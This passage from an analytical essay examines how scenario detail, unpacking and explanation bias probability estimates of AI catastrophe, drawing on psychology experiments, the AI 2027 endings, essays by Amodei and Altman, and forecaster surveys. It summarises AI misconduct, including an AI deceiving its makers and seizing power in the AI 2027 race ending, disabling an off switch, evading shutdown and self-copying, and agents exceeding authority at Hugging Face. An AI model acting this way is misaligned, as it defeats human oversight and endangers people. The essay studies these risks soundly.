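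Professional forecasters did no better. At a conference in Istanbul that July, one group gave a 0.14 percent chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47 percent chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second estimate was more than three times the first, even though adding a condition can't make an outcome more likely.

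Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Some of those who saw the short version may not have thought of Poland. That mistake is more forgivable than the one about Linda, and it probably matters more for AI, because a reader who sees only a summary of a future has to work out without help how that future could come about.

Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling. Students who were given the statement "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" ranked it as more likely than other students ranked "killed one of his employees". Similarly, a reader might find it more believable that an AI system disables its off switch to finish a task than that it disables its off switch at all, or that governments agree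 on strict controls after a frightening accident than that they agree on strict controls at all.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something is possible, but misleading as the main way to estimate a probability. They warned that scenarios can make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. An AI system's plan for a takeover and a laboratory's safety plan can therefore both seem too likely to succeed when described in detail, because the detail makes it easy to overlook the many small things that could go wrong.

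Yudkowsky applies the research to futurists in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. The question applies equally to optimists and pessimists. But readers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a kind of outcome is improbable because the exact events in a detailed story about it will almost certainly never happen.

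Small changes to a question can make the error much less common. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65 percent of the students wrongly gave the second group a higher figure. That share fell to 31 percent when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, and to 25 percent when the question asked for the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage. Someone thinking about AI could likewise imagine 100 worlds with transformative AI and estimate first in how many of them people lose control for any reason, then in how many they lose it in the way a particular story describes.

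### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their view, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. If H is the description a person is judging and A is the alternative, the judged probability of H is:

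s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s stands for support, which is how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. Unpacking a description means listing the cases it contains. This usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of cases they had overlooked and draws their attention to others.

Suppose a reader gives a short summary of catastrophe a support of 2 and a short summary of safety a support of 6. The reader then puts the chance of catastrophe at 2/8, or 25 percent. If unpacking catastrophe doubles its support, the judged chance rises to 4/10, or 40 percent. If unpacking safety doubles its support instead, the judged chance of catastrophe falls to 2/14, or 14 percent. If both double, it stays at 25 percent. But the two may not grow by the same factor. If catastrophe's support doubled while safety's rose only from 6 to 7, the judged chance of catastrophe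 would be 4/11, or 36 percent.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They told 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old farmer who had just had a heart attack, and asked each physician to estimate the chance of one possible outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| He dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
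| He lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so the doctors' probabilities should have added up to 100 percent. The doctors gave too much weight to whichever outcome the question spelled out. When 149 medical students in Toronto judged only two outcomes for the same patient, surviving his hospital stay or dying during it, their average estimates were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99 percent.

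In another test, 59 doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Some estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50 percent on average. Others saw a list that also included appendicitis and two more diseases. They gave those three diseases and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent, although the total should have matched the 50 percent for "none of the above" in the shorter list. Their average estimate for gastroenteritis was 16 percent, compared with 31 percent among the doctors with the shorter list.

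In most discussions of AI risk, the safe future is whatever remains if none of the listed catastrophes happens. Brenner and Koehler, in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, discuss how people who group the alternatives into one leftover category see less evidence for them and overrate the possibility they are judging. Karmarkar (2022) summarised earlier research as showing that people generally think an outcome more likely when they see a list of its causes. A sceptic can therefore fairly object that long lists of AI dangers make catastrophe look too likely if nobody also lists the ways AI could turn out safe.

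Unpacking can affect decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students whether to order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. Twenty percent wanted the scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32 percent did when it also listed four others. A legislator who has heard only one way for AI to go wrong might similarly want fewer precautions than one who has heard five, although both know other ways exist.

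Support theory implies that people's estimates for two possibilities that cover every case should add up to 100 percent, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report totals above and below that. So asking only about "catastrophe" and "safety" doesn't ensure consistent answers. The experiments with doctors involved ordinary diseases and deaths, none of which sounded like science fiction, so they don't show what happens when unpacking reminds people of a possibility but also makes it sound absurd.

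### Explaining an outcome

Merely specifying a future event can make people think it more likely, and Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) note that the effect is especially strong when people imagine or explain the event before judging its likelihood. An early study, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), found that students who imagined Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election thought a Ford victory more likely than did students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning.

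Koehler reviewed studies of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people explain a possibility by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it would account for what they know. While doing this, they interpret the evidence differently, look for different information, and neglect the alternatives. Someone who spends a year writing about how AI kills everybody is in this position, as is an executive who spends a year writing about how it cures cancer.

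Koehler thought that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true would raise their confidence in it. If he was right, merely assuming that transformative AI has arrived could make its arrival seem more likely. This wouldn't matter for comparing the safe and catastrophic futures that follow, but anyone estimating the overall risk should first drop the assumption.

Explaining a second outcome can remove the effect. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a study of 115 baseball fans, recruited early in the 1993 season and given information about the seven teams in one division. Most imagined that the Montreal Expos had won the division and wrote down why this might have happened. Some of them also did the same for a second team. Everyone then estimated the Expos' chance of winning.

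| What the fans explained | Average estimate that the Expos would win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team and hardly any of the fans thought they could win, so explaining a Marlins victory did little to correct the estimates. Similarly, if a reader finds a hopeful story about AI ridiculous, reading it after a catastrophic one may leave their estimate of the risk too high. A catastrophic story that seems ridiculous may do just as little to correct the estimate of someone who has spent a long time imagining a good future.

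In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, 548 students read about two fictional high school football teams. Explaining a convincing win by one team made students favour that team, but the bias disappeared if they also explained a narrow win by the same team, in either order. Hirt and Markman think a second explanation reminds people how unpredictable the result is, and they then start to imagine other possibilities on their own.

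This suggests that two different stories of catastrophe might correct a reader's judgement almost as well as one story of catastrophe and one of safety. But this may not hold for AI, because the students already knew that the other team could win and could easily imagine how. Few readers have a clear idea of how people might keep control of superhuman AI for a century, so they may need somebody to describe it.

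Knowledge also protected people to some extent. Among the fans who explained only an Expos victory, those who knew more about baseball gave lower estimates. But nobody has comparable experience with transformative AI, so even experts may be fairly easy to sway.

### Judging futures together

The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in the 1990s that people can reverse their preferences when they see two options together instead of one at a time. In one study, he asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the new-looking one or $20 for the torn one, while people who saw both offered about $19 and $27.

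Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know that a torn cover is bad. When they see both dictionaries, they can tell that one has twice as many entries.

Something similar may happen with stories about AI. Readers can notice that a machine-made plague is strange as easily as they notice a torn cover. It is easier to miss how strange it would be for people to control superhuman machines for a thousand years, until a reader asks of both stories who is in charge and for how long. But Hsee studied how much people would pay for things, not how likely they thought events were. He and Jiao Zhang later found that side-by-side comparisons can also lead people to exaggerate differences that would matter little to them in practice.

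Writing out more futures can even make judgement worse. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts considered detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. Afterwards, many gave the scenarios probabilities that added up to well over 100 percent. The exercises most affected the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than people with one big idea. Because foxes are open-minded, they could easily see how each scenario might come true.

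Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 100 percent makes them consistent, but not necessarily accurate. If a reader gives 30 and 25 percent to two stories of catastrophe, and 50 and 45 percent to two stories of safety, the total is 150 percent. Dividing each estimate by 1.5 gives a combined probability of about 37 percent for catastrophe and 63 percent for safety. But a third story of catastrophe would have raised that 37 percent. The principle of indifference has the same problem, because its results also depend on how one divides the possibilities.

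These experiments suggest that describing only one future in detail distorts people's judgement, and that describing both in similar detail usually distorts it less. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to compare possibilities that are about equally specific. But describing one future or both provides no evidence about which will happen. The baseball fans who explained an Expos victory had learned nothing about the team that the other fans didn't know, and the Philadelphia Phillies won the division.

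Writing a story can still help someone find evidence. If a writer describing how a government keeps control of AI can't think of a way for it to check what the systems are doing, that is a reason to examine whether one exists. If the writer finds a good one, that is encouraging. In both cases the evidence is whether a workable method exists, not how convincing the story sounds.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

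*AI 2027* is useful for this comparison because it has a catastrophic ending and a hopeful one that share a beginning. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up its own research and stays slightly ahead of a Chinese rival. In 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their best system, Agent-4, has been working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

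In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4 for fear of losing its lead. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than the company. The successor wins the trust of politicians and the public, and makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart that people mistake for a peace treaty. Robots quickly build factories. In 2030, when the AI systems no longer need people, they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

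In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, confirms that it has been deceiving people, and shuts it down. With help from outside researchers, the company builds new systems whose written reasoning people can read and check. The government combines the country's computing power in one project to preserve its lead. The new systems become superhuman but remain obedient, and they help negotiate a real agreement with China. Diseases and poverty largely disappear, and people begin to settle space.

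The authors wrote the catastrophe first and added the hopeful ending later to show a way things could go better. They said the hopeful ending was not a recommendation and relied on optimistic assumptions about how hard alignment is. Writing a second ending is roughly what Hirt and Markman asked the baseball fans to do, and it may have made the authors' own forecasts more balanced. Whether it does the same for readers depends on whether they read the second ending and find it plausible.

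The two endings share a beginning, and both include AI systems that do research better than any human, an economy full of robots, and superhuman machines that take part in diplomacy. All of this is unprecedented, but a reader can set it aside when comparing the endings because it can't make one less likely than the other. Doubt about whether transformative AI will arrive cancels out for the same reason.

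The remaining events in both endings are strange. In the race ending, a machine deceives its makers until it can take over, and almost everybody dies. In the slowdown ending, a machine far more capable than its makers reliably does what they want, and a handful of people direct it without taking power over everyone else. Milder versions of each have happened. AI agents have exceeded their authority, as they did at Hugging Face, and ordinary software obeys its owners every day. But no machine has permanently escaped human control, and there has never been a superhuman machine that reliably did what its makers wanted.

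The endings differ more in how much they leave unexplained about control. In the race ending, AI systems hold power permanently, which requires them to build successors that keep their goals. OpenBrain failed to solve this same alignment problem, but the AIs solve it without much difficulty. This is a gap in the story, although the AIs might have an advantage because they are better researchers than people.

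The slowdown ending has a larger gap. A small committee of officials and company leaders ends up with more power than any government has ever had. The story depends on their rivalries and good sense to stop any one member from seizing all of it. It covers only a few years, and it doesn't explain how voters would remove the committee if it refused to leave, or who would command the systems a century later. A sceptic who complains that the race ending skips difficult steps should make the same complaint about this one.

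### Amodei's optimistic essay

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei describes what the world might look like if everything goes right with AI. He imagines millions of copies of AI systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and compares them to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He expects them to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

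Amodei thinks AI could help prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He thinks developing economies could, in the best case, grow by about 20 percent a year. No country has grown that quickly for long without discovering oil or recovering from a disaster, and nobody is known to have lived to 150.

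Yet the essay is less jarring to read than *AI 2027*, partly by design. Amodei wrote that people often discuss radical futures in the tone of science fiction, with uploaded minds and space travel, and that this leads others to take them less seriously. He therefore concentrated on familiar problems such as cancer and poverty. That was a reasonable way to persuade people, but it also shows how much style can affect how strange a future seems. An equally sober writer could describe the loss of human control as a series of sensible business decisions, much as accounts of gradual disempowerment do.

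Amodei discusses control only briefly in the essay. He proposes that a coalition of democracies should gain a lead in AI, use it to become militarily superior, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they join. He hopes this advantage could last. He doesn't say who inside each democracy would direct the AI systems, or how an electorate could overrule someone who already commanded them.

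He also says he doesn't know how the economy would work once AI could do everything more cheaply than people. He mentions one possibility, a capitalist economy of AI systems that would give people resources based on what the systems judged worth rewarding, with those judgements ultimately derived from human values. People might live comfortably in such an economy, but it looks more like good rule by AI than human control.

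Amodei has since written at length about the dangers. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) discusses AI systems that pursue their own goals, individuals who use AI to make biological weapons, governments that use it to seize power, and widespread loss of work. It also lists AI companies as a possible threat. His full picture of a safe future requires both essays, and the combined story is much less plain, because people face most of the dangers that *AI 2027* describes and survive them all.

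| Story | What has never happened | Who controls the most capable systems | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Machines deceive two governments, take over and kill nearly everyone | The AI systems | How they keep their own successors loyal |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Superhuman machines reliably obey people, and help rival powers to make peace | A small American committee, at least at first | What restrains the committee, and who succeeds it |
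| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Lifespans double, most diseases disappear, and human labour may lose its economic value | A coalition of democracies | Who gives the orders inside each country, and how long the lead lasts |

A story with fewer entries in the second column is not necessarily more likely, because the number of entries depends on how the writer divides up events. The last two columns are more informative, because they contain the questions a careful reader would need answered before believing each story. Judged by those questions, none of the stories does well, and the catastrophic one is not obviously the worst.

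The comparison is somewhat unfair to optimists. Amodei was describing the benefits of AI and never claimed to explain how people would stay in charge of it, while *AI 2027* was meant to describe events in order. Someone could write a much better account of human control than any of these. The slowdown ending also starts after the best system has already turned against its makers, so a story that began with a more cautious company could reach safety with fewer surprises.

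### Would a good future look strange?

Soares, who thinks catastrophe is very likely, also expects the best possible future to look unrecognisably alien. He thinks people would not only become healthier and richer but also build, befriend and perhaps turn into new kinds of minds, with plans that would make our best ideas about the future look quaint. A detailed and accurate description of that future might seem weirder to us than a story in which everyone dies, since people have imagined the end of the world many times.

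In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) suggests that people asked to imagine utopia might describe "a society like ours, but free from its most glaring flaws", with plenty of the things they already want. He calls this common-sense utopia. The best future we could achieve may be so much better that common-sense utopia would be only a slight improvement on the present by comparison, and he recommends acting as if we have almost no idea what that best future would look like.

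These remarks weaken the impression that the good outcome is the normal one, but they don't make a safe future improbable. Soares and MacAskill describe the best futures, and a future can be safe without being close to the best. For example, people might keep control of AI and use it mainly to live longer and work less. MacAskill also describes an intermediate goal he calls viatopia, a society that can guide itself towards very good outcomes because the risk of catastrophe is low, people with different moral views can flourish, and many possible futures remain open. We could aim for viatopia without knowing what people would eventually choose.

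Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite view about how strange the future will seem. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he predicts that astonishing achievements will soon feel routine. He observes that people were amazed when AI could write a good paragraph, then began asking when it would write a good novel. He expects that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, even if intelligence and energy have become far more abundant.

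Altman is probably right that people adapt quickly. A video call across an ocean would have astonished most people in 1950, and now it is ordinary. If the safe future arrives in small steps, it may never feel strange to the people living in it, so the fact that it seems strange to us now is a poor reason to doubt it.

But people can get used to bad changes as easily as good ones. If governments and companies gradually handed their decisions to AI systems, each step might feel routine, and people could lose their influence over the future without experiencing anything that seemed weird. Only a sudden disaster would be certain to feel extraordinary. Altman's observation is therefore a reason to consider both safety and gradual disempowerment more plausible, but it doesn't help us judge which is more likely.

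Altman also doesn't say who would be in control. He says people must first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what we collectively want in the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country has too much of it. He does not explain how to do either. The lakes and the families make the essay reassuring, but they could appear in a story where humans stay in control, in one where AI rules well, or early in one that ends in catastrophe.

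### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. The participants read only headlines, though, and didn't compare a detailed safe future with a detailed catastrophic one. No published study appears to have tested that comparison.

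A suitable experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers would ask all participants to assume that transformative AI has arrived, then randomly assign them to four groups.

| Group | Account of catastrophe | Account of the safe future | Predicted estimate of catastrophe if detail mainly persuades | Predicted estimate if detail mainly sounds strange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One sentence | One sentence | Middle | Middle |
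| 2 | Full story | One sentence | Highest | Lowest |
| 3 | One sentence | Full story | Lowest | Highest |
| 4 | Full story | Full story | Middle | Middle |

The full stories would need the same length, number of steps and opening events, and both would have to make clear who controls the AI systems at the end. Several writers should produce each kind of story so that the result doesn't depend on one writer's talent. Participants would estimate the chance of catastrophe and then rate how strange each story seemed.

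The comparison between the first two groups would be the most interesting. If readers of the full account of the catastrophe gave a higher estimate than readers of the two summaries, the unpacking effect would be stronger than the weirdness discount, and the usual way of discussing AI would be making people too worried. A lower estimate would mean it was making people too complacent. With 400 people in each group, and estimates that typically differed from the average by about 25 percentage points, researchers would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

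Another group could read both full stories but judge them on separate days, which would test whether Hsee's results about prices also hold for probabilities. A third could estimate how many worlds out of 100 end in catastrophe. If asking for a count out of 100 shrank the gaps between the groups, as it shrank the errors about heart attacks, then people who run surveys about AI would have a simple way to make their questions less misleading.

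## What do forecasters say once they assume that powerful AI arrives?

If sceptics give AI catastrophe a low probability mainly because they doubt that powerful AI will arrive, that probability should rise sharply when they assume it will. Several groups of forecasters have now made that assumption, or something close to it.

### An adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers ran it in April and May 2023, after a tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Neither group had persuaded the other, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments.

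The organisers recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. The organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and met opponents on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

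An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy below one trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. This narrow definition excludes a future in which AI systems permanently rule over eight billion powerless people.

| Forecast for 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
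| Existential catastrophe, median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe, range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| AI kills more than 60 percent of people within five years, median | 1% | 32% |

The groups barely converged. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after GPT-4's release. As the last row shows, the groups also disagreed widely about a disaster that most of humanity would not survive, so their dispute was not just about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

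The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The study is more useful for finding out what the disagreement is about.

### Does doubt about arrival explain the gap?

Doubt about whether powerful AI will arrive explains almost none of the gap between sceptics and concerned participants. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. "Powerful" meant that AI exceeded human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains, which is close to superhuman AI.

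If an existential catastrophe requires AI of this kind, we can estimate the risk given its arrival by dividing each group's final forecast of catastrophe by its probability that such AI arrives. The result is about 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the concerned participants. These figures are rough because they combine separate medians, but they show that assuming arrival barely changes the ratio between the groups' estimates. The concerned group's estimate is about 167 times the sceptics' without the assumption and about 170 times with it.

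Rosenberg and colleagues also asked directly for some conditional forecasts. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent, about five times its usual rate, in any year before 2070. The median sceptic gave this a 2 percent chance, and the median concerned participant gave it a 43 percent chance.

| Assumption | Sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe | Concerned participants' median |
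|---|---|---|
| Growth above 15 percent happens | 0.50% | 26% |
| It does not happen | 0.10% | 19.75% |

The sceptics' estimate was five times higher with rapid growth than without it, yet still only about a fiftieth of the concerned group's.

However, rapid growth is a poor proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. One concerned participant, whom the organisers call Stella, pointed out that the question excluded anything produced by AI that humans did not control, so growth that fast would mean people had managed to control very powerful AI, at least for a while. Stella put the risk at 1 percent if the growth happened and about 20 percent if it didn't. Another concerned participant, Vincent, thought that economically useful AI and dangerous AI probably have a lot in common. He put the risk at 60 percent with such growth and 14 percent without it.

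The median of 26 percent doesn't show how differently participants pictured a world with rapid growth. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference.

### What each group imagined

The two groups also disagreed about how widely people would use powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 20.4 percent chance that it would exist by 2100 but people would not use it widely, because it cost too much or they had agreed not to. The concerned group's median was 4 percent. If we exclude those futures and assume that a catastrophe requires wide use, the sceptics' estimate of the risk rises to about 0.17 percent and the concerned group's to 24 percent, so this disagreement explains little of the gap between their estimates.

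The two groups differed more over who would be in charge. The organisers asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

Suppose both groups assume that powerful AI exists in 2090. A typical concerned participant is imagining a world that AI has dominated for 45 years, while a typical sceptic is imagining one that people will dominate for another 360 years. This makes the sceptic's low estimate of the risk much less surprising, because she assumes that people keep a good deal of control even when powerful AI exists.

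The sceptics expected such a long delay because, even if AI could do more than 95 percent of cognitive tasks, the few that remained might be important, much as a small number of difficult situations held back self-driving cars. They also thought AI would need physical abilities to gain power over resources, and that these would take longer to develop than cognitive ones. These are reasons to expect people to keep control for some time after AI surpasses them at most cognitive work, but we can't infer from them what would happen if AI overcame the remaining obstacles by 2050. A better test would give both groups the same date for displacement and then ask them about catastrophe.

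#### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens because of AI | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
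|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the sceptics gave a bad outcome a 30 percent chance and the concerned participants gave it 40 percent. (The columns don't add up to exactly 100 percent because each figure is a separate median.) The concerned group expected most of the danger to come this century, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the whole period.

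This agreement is partly due to the wider question. The sceptics thought one of these outcomes was about 60 times as likely as an existential catastrophe before 2100. They gave a 0.02 percent chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 12 percent. But they gave a 4 percent chance that people would misuse AI in a way that made life much worse, compared with the concerned group's 2 percent. Wars and depressions have made life much worse many times, so the sceptics were most willing to predict the kinds of harm that have precedents.

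### Which claim is extraordinary?

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but, as Rosenberg and colleagues observe, disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to say that AI would kill everyone when humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would go on surviving alongside something smarter than itself.

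The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived. In effect, both groups applied a weirdness discount, but to opposite outcomes.

They treated long arguments in the same way. Teshi, a concerned participant, said that sceptics list the events required for extinction and multiply their probabilities, which she called "default-success" reasoning. She and others on her side instead multiplied the probabilities of the events required for survival, which she called "default-failure".

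In a survey at the end, each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the dispute. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the first argument on the original, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The concerned group did include the sceptics' corresponding argument about extinction. This is weak evidence, since the report quotes only one concerned participant making the point in the survey, but it fits the habit of counting the steps to catastrophe but not the steps to safety.

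Another reader suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because anyone who expects a catastrophe has to explain why the future will be different. A sceptic can simply say that nobody has ever built artificial general intelligence, a technology that could kill everyone, or a supply chain that runs without people. A third reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a bad sign.

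That reply has some force, because the median sceptic's estimate was 0.12 percent after 80 hours of work. But the appeal to precedent explains less than it seems to. Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century, so the fact that nobody had built it cannot be the source of their disagreement.

#### What the sceptics expected instead

The sceptics had several alternatives to catastrophe in mind:

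- AI remains a tool, with effects similar to those of the internet.
- AI acts more independently, but human institutions or other AI systems control it, or it shares human values.
- Humans and AI change together and gradually merge.
- AI causes a collapse of civilisation, and people recover and then either control AI or do without it.
- People develop powerful AI but don't use it widely.

Most of these futures would be at least as strange as a typical story about AI catastrophe. The tool is the most familiar, although no tool has ever outperformed people at nearly all cognitive work. The collapse would be a disaster for everyone who lived through it, though not an existential one. The sceptics had therefore moved probability from one unprecedented future to several others, and they needed positive reasons to think those were more likely.

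#### What would change their minds

The participants searched for events before 2030 that would bring the sceptics and the concerned group closer together. The best they found was a report by METR, or a similar organisation, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance, and if it happened, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. The concerned group gave it a 25 percent chance, and if it did not happen, their median estimate would fall from 25 to about 23 percent. Learning whether it happened would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical member of the concerned group.

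Forecasters also estimated the chance that, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive system of their own after it had sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The sceptics said 5 percent and the concerned group said 30 percent. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was similar, though it is unclear whether stopping a group of agents would count as disabling the system. Even if it did, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe would be only 0.2 percent. Their confidence seems to depend less on predictions about how AI systems will behave than on a general view of how the world changes.

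Forecasters' estimates also depend on whom they trust. The most informative event for the sceptics would be superforecasters becoming worried about AI. If at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median would fall to 6 percent, but the median sceptic would not change their forecast.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach far more people, though each person spends much less time on the questions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts gave about a one in three chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*.

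AI Impacts asks researchers to assume that machines will one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers then divide 100 percent probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). This has an advantage over asking only about catastrophe, because they must also assign probabilities to good outcomes.

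*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Assuming that powerful AI arrives, the median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome about a 5 percent chance. Around two thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome.

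The survey included other questions about extinction or a similarly bad outcome. DailyAI quotes AI Impacts as saying that between a third and a half of respondents gave such an outcome more than a 10 percent chance, depending on which of four questions they answered.

The answers may depend on how the question divides the possibilities. Someone with no opinion who gave each of the five outcomes the same probability would put 40 percent on the two bad ones, close to the one in three that Müller and Bostrom found. The 5 percent for the extremely bad outcome is harder to explain this way, since an equal split would give it 20 percent.

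It is also unclear how well respondents had pictured what they were assuming. In 2023, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines able to do every task would exist by 2047, but gave the same chance to the full automation of labour only by 2116. Part of the difference could be the time it takes to adopt new machines, but 69 years is a long time for employers to keep paying people who are slower and more expensive than the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that changing the wording of a question can change the answers a lot, and that surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what AI can achieve.

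### Forecasts made in 2026

More recent conditional forecasts appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The panel answered once on the assumption that AI progress would be slow until 2030, and once on the assumption that it would be rapid. The median expert's answers were:

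| AI in 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario is close to assuming that transformative AI arrives within four years. The 10 percent covers extinction but also disasters that kill one person in ten, from which humanity could recover. The remaining 90 percent is not the probability of a safe future, because people could permanently lose control of AI without a tenth of them dying.

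The slow scenario does not rule out transformative AI either, since AI could be a mere assistant in 2030 and still transform the world by 2060. The fivefold difference between the rows is therefore the effect of rapid progress this decade, not of transformative AI arriving at all. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would increase the risk by giving people less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed 10 percent of humanity.

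People could also keep control of AI and use it badly. The median expert thought that if AI progressed rapidly, there would be a 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

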